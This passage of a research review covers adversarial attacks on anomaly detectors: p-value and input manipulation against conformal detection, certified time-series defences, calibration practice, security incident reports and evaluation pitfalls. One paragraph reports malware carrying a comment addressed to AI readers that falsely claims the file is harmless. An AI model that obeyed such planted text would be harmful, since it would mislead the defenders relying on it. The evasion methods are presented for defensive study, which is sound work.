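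Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on real card payments, using an isolation forest and batches of 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Changing 20 p-values raised the FDR from 9% to 31%. They changed the p-values directly, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could make real payments that produce those values. They had 141,657 calibration scores. With only 999, one altered payment couldn't have triggered an alarm on its own, so a high floor on the p-values gives some protection against this attack.

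### Attacks on the inputs themselves

Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, altered the data instead of the p-values. They mainly targeted AdaDetect, which trains a classifier to distinguish known normal examples from a mixture of calibration inputs and new inputs. The new inputs include anomalies, so the classifier learns how anomalies differ from normal examples. The training labels don't show which inputs in the mixture are new, so the new normal inputs remain exchangeable with the calibration inputs.

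They first analysed an attacker who knows the model, the data and the correct labels. They call this the oracle setting, though it has nothing to do with an oracle threshold. The attacker alters a of the N₀ normal inputs in a batch of N. If the detector then flags R inputs, the FDR is limited by:

FDR ≤ q·(N₀ − a)/N + a·E[1/R]

R counts as 1 if the detector flags nothing. The first term covers the unaltered normal inputs, which are still exchangeable with the calibration set. The second covers the worst case, in which the detector flags every altered input. If the attacker alters 50 of the 900 normal inputs in a batch of 1,000, and the detector always flags 150 inputs, the limit is 0.085 + 0.333, or about 42%. In a simulation with 50 altered inputs and normally distributed data, the measured FDR was 36%.

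The more practical attack doesn't require knowing the model or the correct labels. The attacker submits the batch, observes which inputs the detector flags, and trains a substitute model on those results. They then alter some of the unflagged inputs just enough for the substitute to flag them, and the detector runs again on the altered batch. The next table shows the results for batches of 900 normal inputs and 100 anomalies, with 200 inputs altered and a target FDR of 10%.

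| Data | FDR before | FDR after | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 8% | 64% | 78% | 95% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 1% | 70% | 84% | 96% |
| Network connections | 4% | 67% | 88% | 96% |
| Mammograms | 4% | 57% | 48% | 78% |

For card payments, these averages imply roughly 170 false alarms per batch instead of about seven. When the attacker altered only ten inputs, the FDR stayed between 7% and 10% on all four datasets. The large attack also worked when the substitute was a neural network and the real detector used a random forest.

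Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher TPR to the choice of targets, since some of the altered inputs were anomalies that the detector had missed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the TPR also rose in the oracle setting, where the attacker altered only normal inputs. The extra alarms also relax the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, so more of the real anomalies are flagged.

The attack is somewhat less practical than it sounds. In the experiments, the attacker chose the unflagged inputs with the lowest p-values. Someone who sees only the verdicts couldn't identify those inputs. Ranking the inputs by the substitute's score might work nearly as well, but the paper doesn't test this. The attacker also needs to control a fifth of the batch.

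The method of Bates and colleagues, which learns only from normal examples, was also vulnerable. Altering 200 of 2,000 inputs raised its FDR from at most 10% to between 41% and 69%. The stricter p-values, which hold for a particular calibration set, didn't consistently protect against the attack. They adjust for bad luck in drawing the calibration set, but not for altered inputs. Zhang and colleagues don't report the TPR for this method, so it isn't clear whether detection also stayed high.

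A stricter target might remove some of the false alarms, since the attacker changes each input as little as possible and many may score only just high enough to be flagged. But with AdaDetect's 1,000 calibration scores and a target of 1%, the procedure would have to flag either at least 100 inputs or none, and each batch contains only 100 anomalies. A defender could still raise a threshold on the raw scores, but would lose the guarantee.

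### Calibrating on the expected attack

A defender who knows how the attacker will alter the inputs can alter the calibration set in the same way, which makes the calibration data and the attacked inputs exchangeable again. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, this therefore restored the target of 95% of label sets including the true label. With a threshold from clean traffic and the smaller of two attack budgets, the share was only 85% on HIKARI-2021, 39% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 9% on RT-IoT2022. After recalibration, the sets on CIC-IDS-2018 contained an average of 4.2 of the five labels.

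The first theorem assumes that the attacker draws each change at random from the distribution used in calibration, independently of the traffic, but a real attacker would look for changes that work. In one test on CIC-IDS-2018, the attacker tried 20 random changes to each record, querying the model each time, and kept the one that made the true label look least likely. The share of sets that contained the true label fell to about 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another.

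A second theorem covers any attack, but its guarantee drops by the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the attacked scores. If that distance is 0.2, a 95% guarantee falls to 75%. The defender can't know the distance before an attack. A drop from 95% to 76% afterward proves that the distance was at least 0.19, but a stronger attack could increase the distance.

The paper does not test an attacker who targets the threshold itself, and says such an attacker could plausibly do more damage. Knowing the threshold would probably add little for an attacker who already pushes the true label's score as far as possible. A better search than 20 random guesses might help more.

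Reweighting the clean calibration set, which doesn't require the defender to know the attack, was much less reliable. This method gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new traffic. On RT-IoT2022 with the larger budget, three runs included the true label 16%, 64% and 73% of the time. The likely reason is that very few clean records resembled the attacked ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach measure this problem with the effective sample size:

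effective size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs share almost all the weight equally, the effective sample size is about 20. The lowest possible p-value for a new input with a similar weight then rises to about 1/21.

### Using only what the attacker can't change

The strongest theorem in the traffic study applies when the score depends only on features that the attacker can't alter. The attack then can't change the score or the set of labels, even if the attacker knows everything, including the threshold.

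The defender has to remove the features the attacker controls directly and any features that depend on them. For example, packets per second changes if the attacker adds packets. To find the dependent features, the defender applies random changes to the controllable ones and removes every feature that changes as a result. On RT-IoT2022, five features remained, and none of the attacks changed the model's input. Accuracy on clean traffic was between 86% and 92%, compared with over 99% for models that used all the features. Under attack, the models that used all the features were 5% to 12% accurate.

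The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to change five listed features. One is the duration of the connection, which the paper's introduction includes among the things an attacker can influence. The other four describe replies from the machine at the other end, and an attacker may be able to influence those by sending different requests. The experiment didn't allow either kind of change, so the unchanged features confirm only that the method applied its constraints correctly, not that a real attacker would face the same constraints.

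These theorems concern how often the sets contain the true label, averaged over all kinds of traffic, so they don't directly limit false alarms. For some rare attacks, the sets contained the true label only 48% to 60% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised the worst of these figures to at least 94%. It would also limit false alarms. If an operator raises an alarm only when the set leaves out "normal", at most 5% of normal traffic should trigger one, provided the calibration matches the attack.

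### Certified detection for time series

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can reverse the detector's decision on a particular input. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, certify decisions on windows of 50 time steps. They measure changes by dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance computed after stretching or compressing the two series to line them up. If an attacker moves a single spike of height 1 in an otherwise flat series by one step, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered series is √2, or about 1.41, but the DTW distance is 0.

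The method adds random noise to the window 1,000 times, scores each noisy copy and uses the median as the anomaly score. A small change to the window can move the median only so far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker changes the window by a Euclidean distance of at most r, the new median must lie between these two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

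For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. So if the 31st percentile is above the threshold, no change of that size can silence the alarm. If the 69th is below the threshold, no such change can cause a false one. (The percentiles are estimates from the noisy copies, so each bound holds with 99.9% confidence.)

The last step converts r into a DTW distance e:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and otherwise 0

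To calculate R and M, the method finds how far each reading is from the highest and lowest readings within four time steps. M is the largest of these differences, and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both are 0 for a flat series, so e equals r. In the series with one spike, nine readings have a difference of 1, so R is 3. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, r can't exceed about 1.2, so this window gets no certificate.

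The DTW certificate protects against time shifts less well than its name suggests. Its proof shows that every series within a DTW distance of e is also within a Euclidean distance of r, where the ordinary certificate already applies. It therefore restates the existing protection in terms of DTW distance without covering any new inputs.

(The published maximum radii for one detector reach 2.35 with σ = 0.5, about twice what 1,000 noisy copies can support. Some settings may have differed from those in the paper.)

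Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets. Here are some of the results for σ = 0.5:

| Data and detector | F1 before | F1 with smoothing | Share of inputs certified | Average certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.1% | 0.037 |
| MSL, COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.9% | 0.057 |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.6% | 0.013 |
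| Card payments, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

Smoothing sometimes improved detection and sometimes made it much worse. The share of certified inputs can mislead, as the last row shows, because a certificate proves that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A detector that never raised an alarm could have a certificate for every input.

The certified distances are also small. Raising every reading in a flat 50-step window by 0.1 moves the window a distance of about 0.71, well above every average in the table. Adding more noise increases the certified distances but can worsen detection. For COUTA on the SMD dataset, raising σ from 1 to 2 increased the average distance from 0.121 to 0.456 but cut F1 from 0.673 to 0.315.

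Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with DTW changes of up to 1.0, far beyond most of the certified distances. On the UCR-1 dataset, the attack reduced F1 from 0.682 to 0.084 without a defence. Under attack, F1 was 0.948 with their defence and 0.761 with an older smoothing method. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one attack, and the certificate doesn't guarantee the result.

### Combining a certificate with a limit on false alarms

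A conformal threshold limits the average false positive rate on unaltered inputs, but this guarantee doesn't apply once an attacker alters them. A robustness certificate applies to every attack within a specified distance of the original input, but it doesn't limit the detector's error rate on unaltered inputs. A defender can combine the two if the certificate limits how much an attack can change the detector's score.

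Suppose a conformal threshold of 4 keeps the FPR at or below 1% on clean data, and no permitted change can move any score by more than 1 point. Raising the threshold to 5 then keeps the FPR at or below 1% under any permitted attack, even if the attacker knows the new threshold. The detector still catches an anomaly that originally scores 7, because its score can't fall below 6, but it can miss one that originally scores 5.5, because that score can fall to 4.5. According to *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, several earlier conformal methods rely on this kind of limit on how far an attack can move a score.

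This works against strong attacks only if anomalies score very high. In the earlier estimate for PatchCore, PGD shifted the scores of normal and defective images by about 2.9 standard deviations each. Under such an attack, a threshold that kept the FPR at 1% would catch half the defects only if their average score before the attack were about 8 standard deviations above that of normal images. PatchCore's AUROC on clean images corresponds to a separation of about 3.3 standard deviations.

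## Reports from deployed systems

Security companies publish accounts of real attacks almost every week, and many describe attackers who try to look ordinary. These accounts are good evidence that attackers try to hide. They rarely include a detector's scores, so they are little help in judging whether a new threshold would have caught the attackers.

### Malware that imitates a browser

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a spying campaign against governments in Southeast Asia. *QUIC and Covert* (Fakterman, 2026) describes two of the tools used in it, PerfectPioneer and KUKURAT. Both are remote access trojans, which let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. The attackers sent their commands over HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages.

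KUKURAT can also generate ordinary-looking activity as camouflage. *Who Generated the Baseline Your Detector Trusts?* (Wes, 2026), a commentary on Unit 42's findings, lists web requests, temporary files and changes to the Windows registry, where Windows stores its settings. Some of the registry changes copy those Chrome makes when it recovers from a crash.

The attackers had KUKURAT in government networks by March 2026, but they may not have used its camouflage, which is off by default in the published code. An operator could turn it on for a particular victim, and confirming this would take that victim's configuration and a record of what the malware did. Wes also found no comparison of detection with and without the camouflage, and no evidence that it had changed what any detector learned to treat as normal.

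Whether the camouflage would work depends on how the detector calculates its score. Suppose the malware performs 20 actions, 10 of which are rare on that network, and then adds 980 imitation browser actions. Here is what three invented detectors would make of it:

| Score | Without camouflage | With camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the program's actions that are rare | 50% | 1% |
| Number of rare actions | 10 | 10 |
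| Share that are rare for this particular program | 50% | 99% |

A new threshold probably can't restore detection for the first detector, because many normal programs will have more than 1% rare actions. The second detector doesn't need a new threshold. The third scores the malware as more suspicious than before, since there is no reason for a program that isn't a browser to repair Chrome's settings. Wes makes the same point about checking which program produced the activity.

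### Fraud that makes up 4% of the traffic

Other attackers produce ordinary-looking traffic on a huge scale. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) describes cheap television boxes that play video advertisements in a hidden window. The boxes request these advertisements under the names of well-known streaming apps that they aren't running. At its peak, the operation made about 40 billion requests a day, more than 4% of the connected-television traffic observed by the security company HUMAN.

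A threshold at the 99th percentile of recent unlabelled traffic would catch at most a quarter of these requests. (The article doesn't say that HUMAN or anyone else sets thresholds this way.)

HUMAN's researchers found other signs of the fraud. About 80% of US requests for one copied app came through residential proxies, which are home internet connections rented out to strangers. A few cheap device models also sent nearly all their requests to one family of apps, whereas ordinary televisions spread theirs across many. This second sign is visible only across many requests, so a detector that scores each request separately would miss it at any threshold.

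### Attempts with a known result

*Gorbag APT group hits Ukrainian courts and city councils with self-deleting malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attempt to evade detection and a test of whether it worked. A group that the security company ESET calls Gorbag has been breaking into Ukrainian courts, councils and defence organisations. One version of its malware began with a comment for any AI that might read the file, claiming that the program was harmless and generated prime numbers. ESET gave the file to two AI assistants, and both recognised it as malware. The test was small and used AI assistants rather than anomaly detectors, but it shows why an attempt at evasion shouldn't count as a success.

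Infosecurity Magazine's *Suspected Chinese APT Rebuilds EggStreme Malware After Exposure* describes another case, in which the evasion worked. The security company Bitdefender first described the EggStreme spying software in September 2025. Within 12 days, the operators had compiled a version that protected its configuration differently. Two weeks later they changed the cipher in another component, and by late October they had changed it again. Bitdefender thought the new ciphers offered little protection, but they defeated detections built for the old one.

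Those detections matched a known pattern, so they had no anomaly score to recalibrate. The dates are still useful because they suggest that the operators responded in less than two weeks, whereas most of the laboratory experiments never let the attacker respond to a new defence. The operators kept their broader methods, such as getting legitimate programs to load malicious code, so a detector that scored those behaviours might have kept working for longer.

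Some attackers disable the detector instead of evading it, and resetting the threshold can't restore detection while the detector is off. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, maintained tools that its partners could use to disable security software on victims' computers, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

### Early tools for flooding detectors

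Attackers have had tools for causing false alarms since at least 2001. That year a program called Stick used the public rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, to build packets that would set off its alarms. Another program, Snot, did much the same. Snort's rules describe known attacks, for example by listing text that appears in a malicious web request. A packet containing that text could trigger an alarm even if no attack was under way, and thousands of these packets could cause so many false alarms that a real one would be hard to find.

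Many of the forged packets were made to look like part of connections that didn't exist. Snort's developers added an option to ignore packets unless the two computers had first completed a TCP handshake. An attacker who forges a source address normally can't complete the handshake, because the replies go to the forged address. The option didn't help with protocols that have no handshake.

Like false-alarm attacks on anomaly detectors, these floods use up the time of the people who read the alarms. But a Snort rule either matches or doesn't, so the operator has no score threshold to raise. They can instead switch off the flooded rule, and the other rules will keep working. An anomaly detector often has a single threshold for everything, and raising it to stop a flood may also hide a real intrusion.

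A flood also doesn't change Snort's rules, though it can shift a threshold that follows recent scores. So Stick and Snot show that people built tools to flood detectors, but they aren't evidence of what recalibration can fix.

### How Cisco sets thresholds

A more routine reason for vendors to reset thresholds is that they keep retraining their detectors. Cisco has published a method for keeping the false positive rate the same from one version to the next. For example, a customer who has chosen to tolerate blocking about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests shouldn't find that a new version blocks 1 in 200.

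The method uses only the scores of benign traffic. It estimates the FPR at each threshold and converts the raw scores to a fixed scale on which each value stands for a particular FPR. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 0.1% to 0.01%. A customer can block requests above 0.50, raise an alert above 0.30 and add a note to the logs above 0.10. Each new version comes with its own conversion, so these settings still correspond to the same FPRs.

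Cisco leaves attacks out of the calculation because attackers change tactics when detectors improve. Benign traffic is easier to collect and usually more stable.

It takes a lot of benign traffic, though. With n benign inputs and a false positive rate of p, the expected number of false alarms is np, and it varies by about 2√(np) in either direction at 95% confidence. For the estimate to be within 50% of the true rate, 2√(np) has to be at most np/2, which means np must be at least 16. This gives Cisco's rule of 16/p:

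| Target FPR | Benign inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 million |

Cisco tested the method on a public set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The legitimate payments would have been enough to calibrate for a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, but even all of them would have been far too few for the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson's calculation called for.

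The benign sample used to set the threshold also has to contain almost no attacks. According to Cisco, attacks are usually less than 0.1% of traffic, but even 0.1% is too much if the threshold is set to flag 1 in 10,000 of the sample, because it would then catch at most a tenth of the attacks.

Cisco says the method is accurate as long as benign traffic stays fairly constant, and that it doesn't replace checks on detection quality. Those checks matter most during an evasion attack, which can lower the true positive rate without changing the false positive rate.

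### Twenty disruptions and 52 false positives

Telephone and internet companies use anomaly detectors to find failures in their own networks, mostly without an attacker in mind. Graf, Du and colleagues (2026), from Swisscom, Deutsche Telekom and the French engineering school INSA-Lyon, propose a common design for such systems in *A Framework for a Network Anomaly Detection Architecture*. The draft describes a real deployment with 20 monitored service disruptions and 52 false positives.

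Anjum (2026) points out in *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection* that the draft provides no way to tell whether the ratio is acceptable or improving, or how it compares with another detector's.

If each disruption caused exactly one correct alarm, the precision would be 20/72, or about 28%. The FPR depends on how many times the detector could have raised a false alarm. If it checked a single service every minute, 52 false positives would give an FPR of about 1 in 10,000 over a year, but 3.6% over a day. Even knowing the FPR wouldn't be enough to decide whether the detector was worth having. If each false alarm took half an hour to investigate, all 52 would take 26 hours, which might be worthwhile if the detector shortened one serious outage.

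The counts also apply to only one threshold. A slightly higher one might have removed 40 of the false positives without missing a disruption, or it might have missed half the disruptions, and we would need the scores to know.

Slides for the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, do give scores for one outage in a system called Cosmos Bright Lights, the same name that Graf and colleagues' draft uses for its deployment. The system ran six checks:

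| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop in traffic | 1.0 |
| Changes to the announced routes | 1.0 |
| Lost sessions between routers | 0.76 |
| Missing traffic | 0.13 |
| Interface going down or up | Did not apply |
| Spike in the number of traffic flows | Did not apply |

The highest overall "concern score" was 0.36, even though two of the checks reached 1.0. The operators concluded that the system had worked as designed. A reader would also need the concern scores from ordinary days to know how far the operators could move the threshold. The outage stood out clearly if those scores never pass 0.1, but only barely if they often reach 0.3.

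### What an incident report would have to record

Published incidents can't show how often attacks succeed, because the most successful ones may never be discovered. Suppose a detector misses 60 of 100 intrusions, and investigators later find five of those 60 by other means. They then know of 45 intrusions, including five the detector missed, so its miss rate appears to be 11% instead of 60%. Published reports can also overstate how often attacks succeed, since a clever evasion makes a more interesting report than a routine detection.

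An incident report that confirms only that a detector missed an intrusion isn't enough to tell whether a new threshold would help. For example, two companies might each miss an intrusion that scores 5 because their thresholds are set at 6. At the first, only 0.1% of normal inputs score above 4.5, so lowering the threshold to 4.5 would catch the intrusion with few added false alarms. At the second, 8% of normal inputs score above 4.5, so the same change would overwhelm the people who check alarms.

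To tell these cases apart, a report would need to include:

1. The threshold at the time, and the rule and data that the operator used to set it.
2. The scores of the malicious inputs, including those that raised no alarm.
3. The scores of normal inputs from before and during the attack. By Cisco's rule, checking an FPR of 1 in 1,000 takes about 16,000 of them.
4. Any later change to the threshold, the TPR and FPR on both sides of the change, and whether the attacker then changed methods.

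To measure the effect of camouflage such as KUKURAT's, Wes proposes a further comparison in which harmless recorded events are replayed to the detector offline. The incident stays the same, and only the program producing the background activity changes. If the intrusion's score is lower when the malware produces that activity, the camouflage works against that detector.

Graf and colleagues want detection systems to preserve the data behind each alarm, so that engineers can run an improved detector on the same inputs. This works well for false alarms, but a successful evasion raises no alarm, so operators would also have to keep data from periods when nothing seemed wrong. Swisscom's 2024 presentation to IEPG, a meeting of network engineers, recommended a standard format for labelled incidents, which would make it easier for operators to share them with vendors and universities.

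Attackers may also destroy the evidence. *Hackers target government Windows systems in Asia with new malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes NetamLoader, a program that could interfere with Windows security scanning and delete system logs. Kaspersky, the security company that found it, detected it on only one computer. To reconstruct the scores after such an attack, an operator needs a copy of the records on a machine the attacker can't reach.

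## Studies of how detectors are evaluated, and a test protocol

Laboratory researchers have the scores that most incident reports leave out, but they can still misjudge a detector by choosing its threshold with the test labels, repeating a run until the result looks good, or trusting a metric that hides the problem. Several recent studies measured how much these choices matter, and their findings suggest how to test whether a new threshold restores detection after an attack.

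### Choosing the threshold with the test labels

In many published tests on MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs, researchers choose the threshold using the labels of the same photographs they test the detector on. To see how such thresholds cope with defects that weren't available when they were chosen, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), in *The Threshold Paradox*, set a threshold using only some of the labelled defects, then counted how many of all the defects it missed. With a tenth of the defects available, it missed 30 of the 92 leather defects and 58 of the 119 screw defects. With three tenths, it still missed 21 screw defects.

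Leaving whole types of defect out of the data used to set the threshold could hurt detection even more. When the threshold for tiles came from data without two kinds of surface damage, the detector missed 28 of 30 defects. It missed none when the data included them.

(Cools and colleagues write that they picked the threshold with the highest AUROC, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. They probably maximised a similar quantity for a single threshold, such as TPR − FPR.)

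A threshold fitted to one attack, such as the threshold that restored detection for Hussain and colleagues' flood detector, could fail in the same way on another attack.

Cools and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from normal images alone. Switching to such a threshold, the 97.5th percentile of normal scores, cut the accuracy of Dinomaly, a recent detector, from 98% to 79%. Dinomaly should then have flagged about 2.5% of sound products. It caught every defect, but the published accuracy and F1 imply that it also flagged roughly three quarters of the sound products.

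The cause was probably the choice of normal images, not the lack of labels. Dinomaly and PatchCore both gave lower scores to their training images than to new normal images. PatchCore stores its training images for comparison, so they are bound to score low. Setting the threshold on held-out images should avoid much of this problem, and Cools and colleagues' own detector reached 95% accuracy with a threshold set this way.

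Researchers can also avoid a biased threshold by reporting a metric that doesn't need one. In *Anomaly Detection* (2021), Fourure, Javaid and colleagues warned that choosing thresholds on the test set makes F1 scores hard to compare, and suggested reporting only AUROC.

However, test labels can inflate AUROC too, if they are used to choose among checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules. A popular benchmark's code kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set, which raised the average AUROC of 12 detectors by 5.1 points compared with using the last checkpoint.

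Lu and Yan then chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured its AUROC on the other half. About half the gain disappeared. The rest was a real improvement, but a defender without labelled anomalies couldn't have obtained it.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Luck can also make a detector look good, especially on time series with only one anomaly. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with detectors that had no skill. Some gave random noise as their scores, and others gave a random walk, which drifts up and down.

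For years, researchers used a rule called point adjustment, which gives full credit for a whole anomalous stretch if the detector flags one point in it. When Lyu tested this rule on synthetic data, random noise got an F1 of 0.89. Newer measures were meant to fix this problem. Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly in time. *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) proposes VUS-ROC, an extension of AUROC, and VUS-PR, an extension of AUC-PR. Both average over all thresholds and over several margins around the labelled anomaly.

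Lyu ran the unskilled detectors on 250 time series and kept the best score from 1, 10 or 41 attempts. The table shows how often that score was at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUC-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

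A rough calculation explains the AUROC figures. A random walk changes slowly, so it gives a short anomaly almost the same score throughout. That score could rank anywhere among the scores of normal points, so the AUROC could be anything from 0 to 1. Ten of Lyu's 41 attempts were random walks. If all AUROC values are equally likely, the chance that at least one of the ten exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The measured share was 60%.

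AUC-PR is harder to inflate because the anomalies are rare, with the typical one covering 0.34% of its series. Even a random walk that ranks the anomaly above 95% of the normal points has a precision of only about 6%. Inflation is still possible, though. On NAB, another collection of time series, the best of 41 attempts matched the real detectors on VUS-PR in a quarter of cases.

Lyu recommends reporting how many runs a result is based on. A defender has to pick a detector before the attack, so researchers should report the detector's average result over several training runs, along with the spread. An attacker can try many times and use whatever works, so researchers should report an attack's best result.

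### A high AUROC with almost no detections

Even an honestly measured AUROC can say little about a detector in use. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested detectors that record how the programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. They set each threshold at the highest score of any benign process in a validation set. Here are four of their results, averaged over five training runs:

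| Detector and dataset | AUROC | AUC-PR | F1 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, Trace | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Magic, Theia | 0.976 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Velox, Cadets | 0.840 | 0.266 | 0.007 |
| Theseus, Theia | 0.994 | 0.551 | 0.251 |

Suppose a computer runs 100,000 benign processes and two malicious ones, and 300 benign processes score higher than both malicious ones. The AUROC is 0.997, because each malicious process outscores 99.7% of the benign ones. But an analyst has to check 301 processes to find the first malicious one, and the AUC-PR is only 0.005. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises the same concern that AUROC covers every FPR, whereas people looking for rare anomalies usually care only about very low ones.

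The thresholds were also part of the problem, because one odd benign process could push them very high, as with GDN. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold on Theia to 0.6 times its original value, F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.623, while the FPR rose only from about 0.0001 to 0.0003. No threshold they tried helped much on Cadets or on another dataset, FiveDirections. They needed the test labels to see these improvements, so an operator without those labels might not have found the better threshold.

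They also tried a simple rule that flagged any program whose name or path hadn't appeared in training. It had the highest F1 on all four main datasets at the chosen thresholds. A detector's F1 therefore means little unless it is compared with the F1 of a simple method.

### Inverted rankings without an attacker

An AUROC below 0.5 can occur on clean data, so it is not clear evidence of an attack. Researchers often turn an ordinary image collection into an anomaly test by treating nine classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) did this with three collections, using each class in turn as the anomaly. The study tested a nearest-neighbour detector, an isolation forest and LOF, both on raw pixels and on compressed features from an autoencoder. Each row below summarises 30 results, one for each class in each collection.

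| Images | Input | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Features | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Features | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette | Features | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

Leakage is the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. It would be about 0.9 if the ten classes were equally common and completely mixed, and CIFAR-10 and Imagenette come close to that. When leakage is this high, images of a held-out class can lie among many normal images, while some normal images lie far from everything else and get higher anomaly scores.

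An AUROC of 0.49 counts as an inversion, so some of these inversions are too small to matter. But for CIFAR-10's features, half the results were below 0.5 and only 3% were between 0.45 and 0.55, so nearly all of those inversions were clear.

Reversing the scores would improve detection of some classes and worsen it for others, and as Ascárate and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. A researcher should check the same class on clean data before blaming an attack for an inverted ranking.

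### A protocol for testing recalibration

The protocol below is a synthesis of steps from these studies and earlier ones. None of them used all the steps.

The first step is to divide the data into four parts:

1. Normal inputs for training the detector.
2. Other normal inputs for setting the original threshold.
3. Labelled inputs for choosing checkpoints and settings.
4. Test inputs that nobody uses until the detector and its threshold are final.

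If the data has dates, the test inputs should be the most recent, as in Guerra and colleagues' study. That avoids the overlap between training and test data that a random split probably caused in Ozbek and colleagues' study. The researcher then runs the detector on the clean test inputs and records the results for each class or product separately.

The next step is to run three attacks, one that alters only normal inputs, one that alters only anomalies and one that alters both. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) made an early case for testing false alarms as well as evasion. It studied detectors that pick out images unlike a classifier's training data, and found that small changes to an image could cause both kinds of mistake. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reported the AUROC on clean data and under each of the three attacks.

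Evaluators should attack normal and anomalous inputs separately because most real attackers can't alter both. They should also attack different shares of the normal inputs, such as 1%, 5% and 100%, to cover both floods and shifts that affect every input.

All these attacks should target the anomaly score itself. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* describes a defence that was originally tested only against attacks on the classifier's label, and reports that an attack on the detector's whole calculation was more effective.

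### Three thresholds for each attack

For each attack, the researcher measures the TPR and FPR at three thresholds:

- **The original threshold** gives the damage if nobody responds.
- **A threshold refitted without labels**, for instance at the 99th percentile of recent scores, gives the recovery that an operator could realistically expect. The recent scores should include attacked inputs in a stated proportion, since the attacker can influence this threshold.
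- **The oracle threshold** gives the upper limit on recovery, by a criterion fixed in advance.

The oracle threshold helps to locate the fault, even though defenders rarely have the labels needed to compute it during an attack. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), a paper about time series, compares a detector's F1 with its F1 at the oracle threshold. If the oracle F1 is much higher, the threshold is in the wrong place. If the oracle F1 is also low, moving the threshold won't help much.

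*CRAFTIIF* attributes a low oracle F1 to features that can't separate anomalies from normal data, but the cause may instead be the anomaly score, because a different score computed from the same features might separate them. F1 also depends on how common anomalies are, so a limit on the FPR is a better criterion when anomalies are rare.

The detector's and the oracle's results have to follow the same scoring rules. On one dataset in *CRAFTIIF*, the detector's F1 of 0.641 exceeded the oracle's 0.527, which should be impossible. This happened because only the detector's score included point adjustment. With point adjustment, the oracle's F1 was 0.887.

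An oracle threshold can also perform well partly by chance if the test contains only a few anomalies. A researcher can check for this with Lu and Yan's method, choosing the threshold on one half of the attacked data and measuring detection on the other. The result is also a fair estimate of the detection a defender could achieve after labeling some of the attacked inputs.

### Ties, histograms and low false positive rates

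AUROC should count a tie between an anomaly and a normal input as half, but some software doesn't do this. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, found that processing tied inputs one at a time can make the AUROC depend on the order of the data. If one anomaly and one normal input have the same score, such software reports 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

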